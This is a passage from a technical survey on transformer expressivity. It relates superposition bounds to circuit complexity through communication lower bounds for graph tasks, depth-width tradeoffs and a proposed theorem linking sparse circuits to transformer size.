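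Bounds on superposition also concern a network of a given width, while the circuit-complexity results concern families of networks that handle inputs of increasing length. Membership in TC0 is trivial for a single model with a maximum input length, because a constant-depth circuit could store every answer. Hänni et al. and Adler and Shavit also choose their codes at random, so a uniform family of such networks would need explicit codes, like the eight-feature layout, and new proofs about their errors.

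Neither the superposition accounts nor the circuit-complexity results show much about which solutions training finds. Newgas points out that the sparse constructions do not address this question, and in tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, only models trained from scratch used summed states.

### Width, depth and communication

Circuit classes ignore polynomial factors, so a useful connection would need a finer measure. One candidate is the amount of information that positions exchange. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) considers a transformer that must decide whether any two nodes in a graph have edges to each other. Each of the n nodes has its own position, whose input lists the node's outgoing edges. The paper proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the product of width, precision, heads and layers must be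 at least on the order of n. Even with a logarithmic number of layers, the product of the other three must therefore grow almost linearly with n.

The size of the bound comes from counting the bits that two people must exchange if each holds the edges out of one half of the nodes. To find a pair of opposite edges, they must compare two lists of n²/4 possible edges, which takes on the order of n² bits in the worst case. If they simulate the transformer, they can exchange a number of bits per layer proportional to the product of n, the width, the precision and the number of heads. Dividing the n² bits they need by this factor of n gives the bound.

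If every node has at most d edges, one layer with a width of order d log n is enough. With five edges per node in a graph of 1,000 nodes, each list takes the 43 bits calculated above, instead of about 1,000. Sparsity provably reduces the required width, and the answers are exact on every graph within the degree limit. This is the closest published result to a link between superposition and circuit complexity, although it covers only one simple task.

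Dense graphs can be compressed too. Yehudai and colleagues describe how a 2012 method by Ahn and others could decide connectivity on them. Each node stores a short random sum of its edges, and each edge has opposite signs in the sums of its two endpoints. Adding up the sums for a group of nodes therefore cancels the edges inside the group and leaves those that lead out of it. The sums can be short because connectivity doesn't depend on every individual edge. The method works with high probability and needs on the order of n log³ n memory in total. For 1,000 nodes, that is about a million, roughly the size of the full table of edges, but for a million nodes it is more than 100 times smaller than the table.

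*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) gives similar trade-offs when nodes and edges have separate tokens. In the table, N is the number of nodes plus edges, and ε is any small positive constant.

| Task | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 1 | At least about N, summed over heads |
| Connectivity | Order log N | N^ε is enough |
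| Directed reachability | Order log N | N^(1/2+ε) is enough |
| Opposite edges, any graph of n nodes | Fixed | Order n is needed and enough |
| Opposite edges, at most d per node | 1 | Order d log n is enough |

In 2024, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues didn't know whether padding could replace the extra width for directed reachability. Merrill and Sabharwal's padded construction appears to show that it can, using about n³ tokens for n nodes. All three designs for reachability in logarithmic depth are equivalent to a circuit class, but they require very different amounts of resources.

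The bounds in the table measure communication between positions and allow each MLP to compute any function, regardless of how many neurons that takes. Results on superposition count the neurons within a position but not communication between positions. A theory of parallel traces in transformers would have to account for both neurons and communication.

Another possible measure is the number of gates and wires in a circuit, which is closer to counting neurons and weights, but the known lower bounds are weak. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams that proves superlinear lower bounds on gates and superquadratic lower bounds on wires for threshold circuits of depth two and three. Transformers with dozens of layers are far deeper.

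### The missing theorem

A theorem connecting superposition to circuit complexity could cover all Boolean circuits with L levels and at most m gates per level, on inputs for which at most s gates per level output 1. It would establish that a transformer with on the order of L layers can reproduce any such circuit exactly on these inputs if its number of positions, width and precision exceed thresholds that depend on m and s, but that below those thresholds it cannot reproduce some of them.

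The answer is partly known at both extremes. If s is close to m, the model has to store on the order of m bits per level, and one coordinate or padding token per gate is enough. If s is small and fixed, identifying the active gates takes few bits, but specifying the wiring takes many. With a million gates per level and five active, 93 bits identify the active gates. Adler and Shavit's lower bound, which omits constants, is still about 4,500 neurons for a network that must be able to implement any wiring. Padded transformers can avoid that bound by putting the wiring into their positional encodings, as London and Kanade do.

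With a million gates per level, the construction by Hänni and colleagues saves neurons only when fewer than about ten gates are active, whereas the bit count alone would allow savings with up to tens of thousands active. Nobody has shown where between these two figures the limit lies, or how attention changes it. A full theorem would also have to cover features that a model builds over several layers, for which Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound.
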